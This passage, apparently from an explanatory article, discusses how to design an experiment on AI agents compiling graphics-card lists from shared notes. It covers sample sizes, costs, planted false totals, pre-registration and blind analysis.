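Detecting that notes halve the standard deviation takes roughly 18 runs per arm, with the same two error rates. With six runs per arm, as in Forage, the standard deviation would have to fall by about 70% for the same chance of detection.

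The experiment would take 90 runs, with 18 in each arm and 18 for each of the two false totals. At Xie's average costs, they would cost about $540, and building six knowledge bases from six Opus runs each would add about $180. Compiling the correct list by hand might well cost more than all the runs.

For the separately built notes, the number of knowledge bases matters more than the number of runs, because runs that share a base probably share most of their errors. Money for more runs would therefore be better spent on building more knowledge bases.

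### Settling the method before seeing the result

Before the first run, the experimenter should write down the definition, the false totals, the number of runs, the reasons for excluding a run and the main comparison. Otherwise, someone could find agreement afterwards by choosing whether to compare denominators or lists, whether to use the range or the standard deviation, and whether to set aside early runs as a learning period. Five independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Adding runs until the last few match would be even more misleading.

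Xiao and Yu fixed their main measures and their rule for detecting an effect before the main runs. They kept an internal record of these choices but didn't register it with an outside body, so readers have to trust that it didn't change.

Physicists have a stricter practice called blind analysis. They hide the result from themselves, often by adding a secret number to the measurement, while they decide which data to keep and how to correct for errors. Once they have settled the method, they reveal the result and accept it, whatever it is. This keeps researchers from ending their search for mistakes as soon as the answer matches an earlier one.

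The graphics-card experiment could also use blinding in two places. The people who compile the correct list shouldn't see the agents' totals, and whoever scores the lists shouldn't know which arm each came from. The agents with no totals in their notes are already blinded, because they must choose their counting method without knowing what earlier runs found. The false total resembles the physicists' secret number, except that the agents can see it and nobody tells them to subtract it.

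Blinding wouldn't protect against a bad definition. If the written rule left out cards a buyer would want, the notes and the correct list would both omit them, and an agent could score 100% while missing every one.
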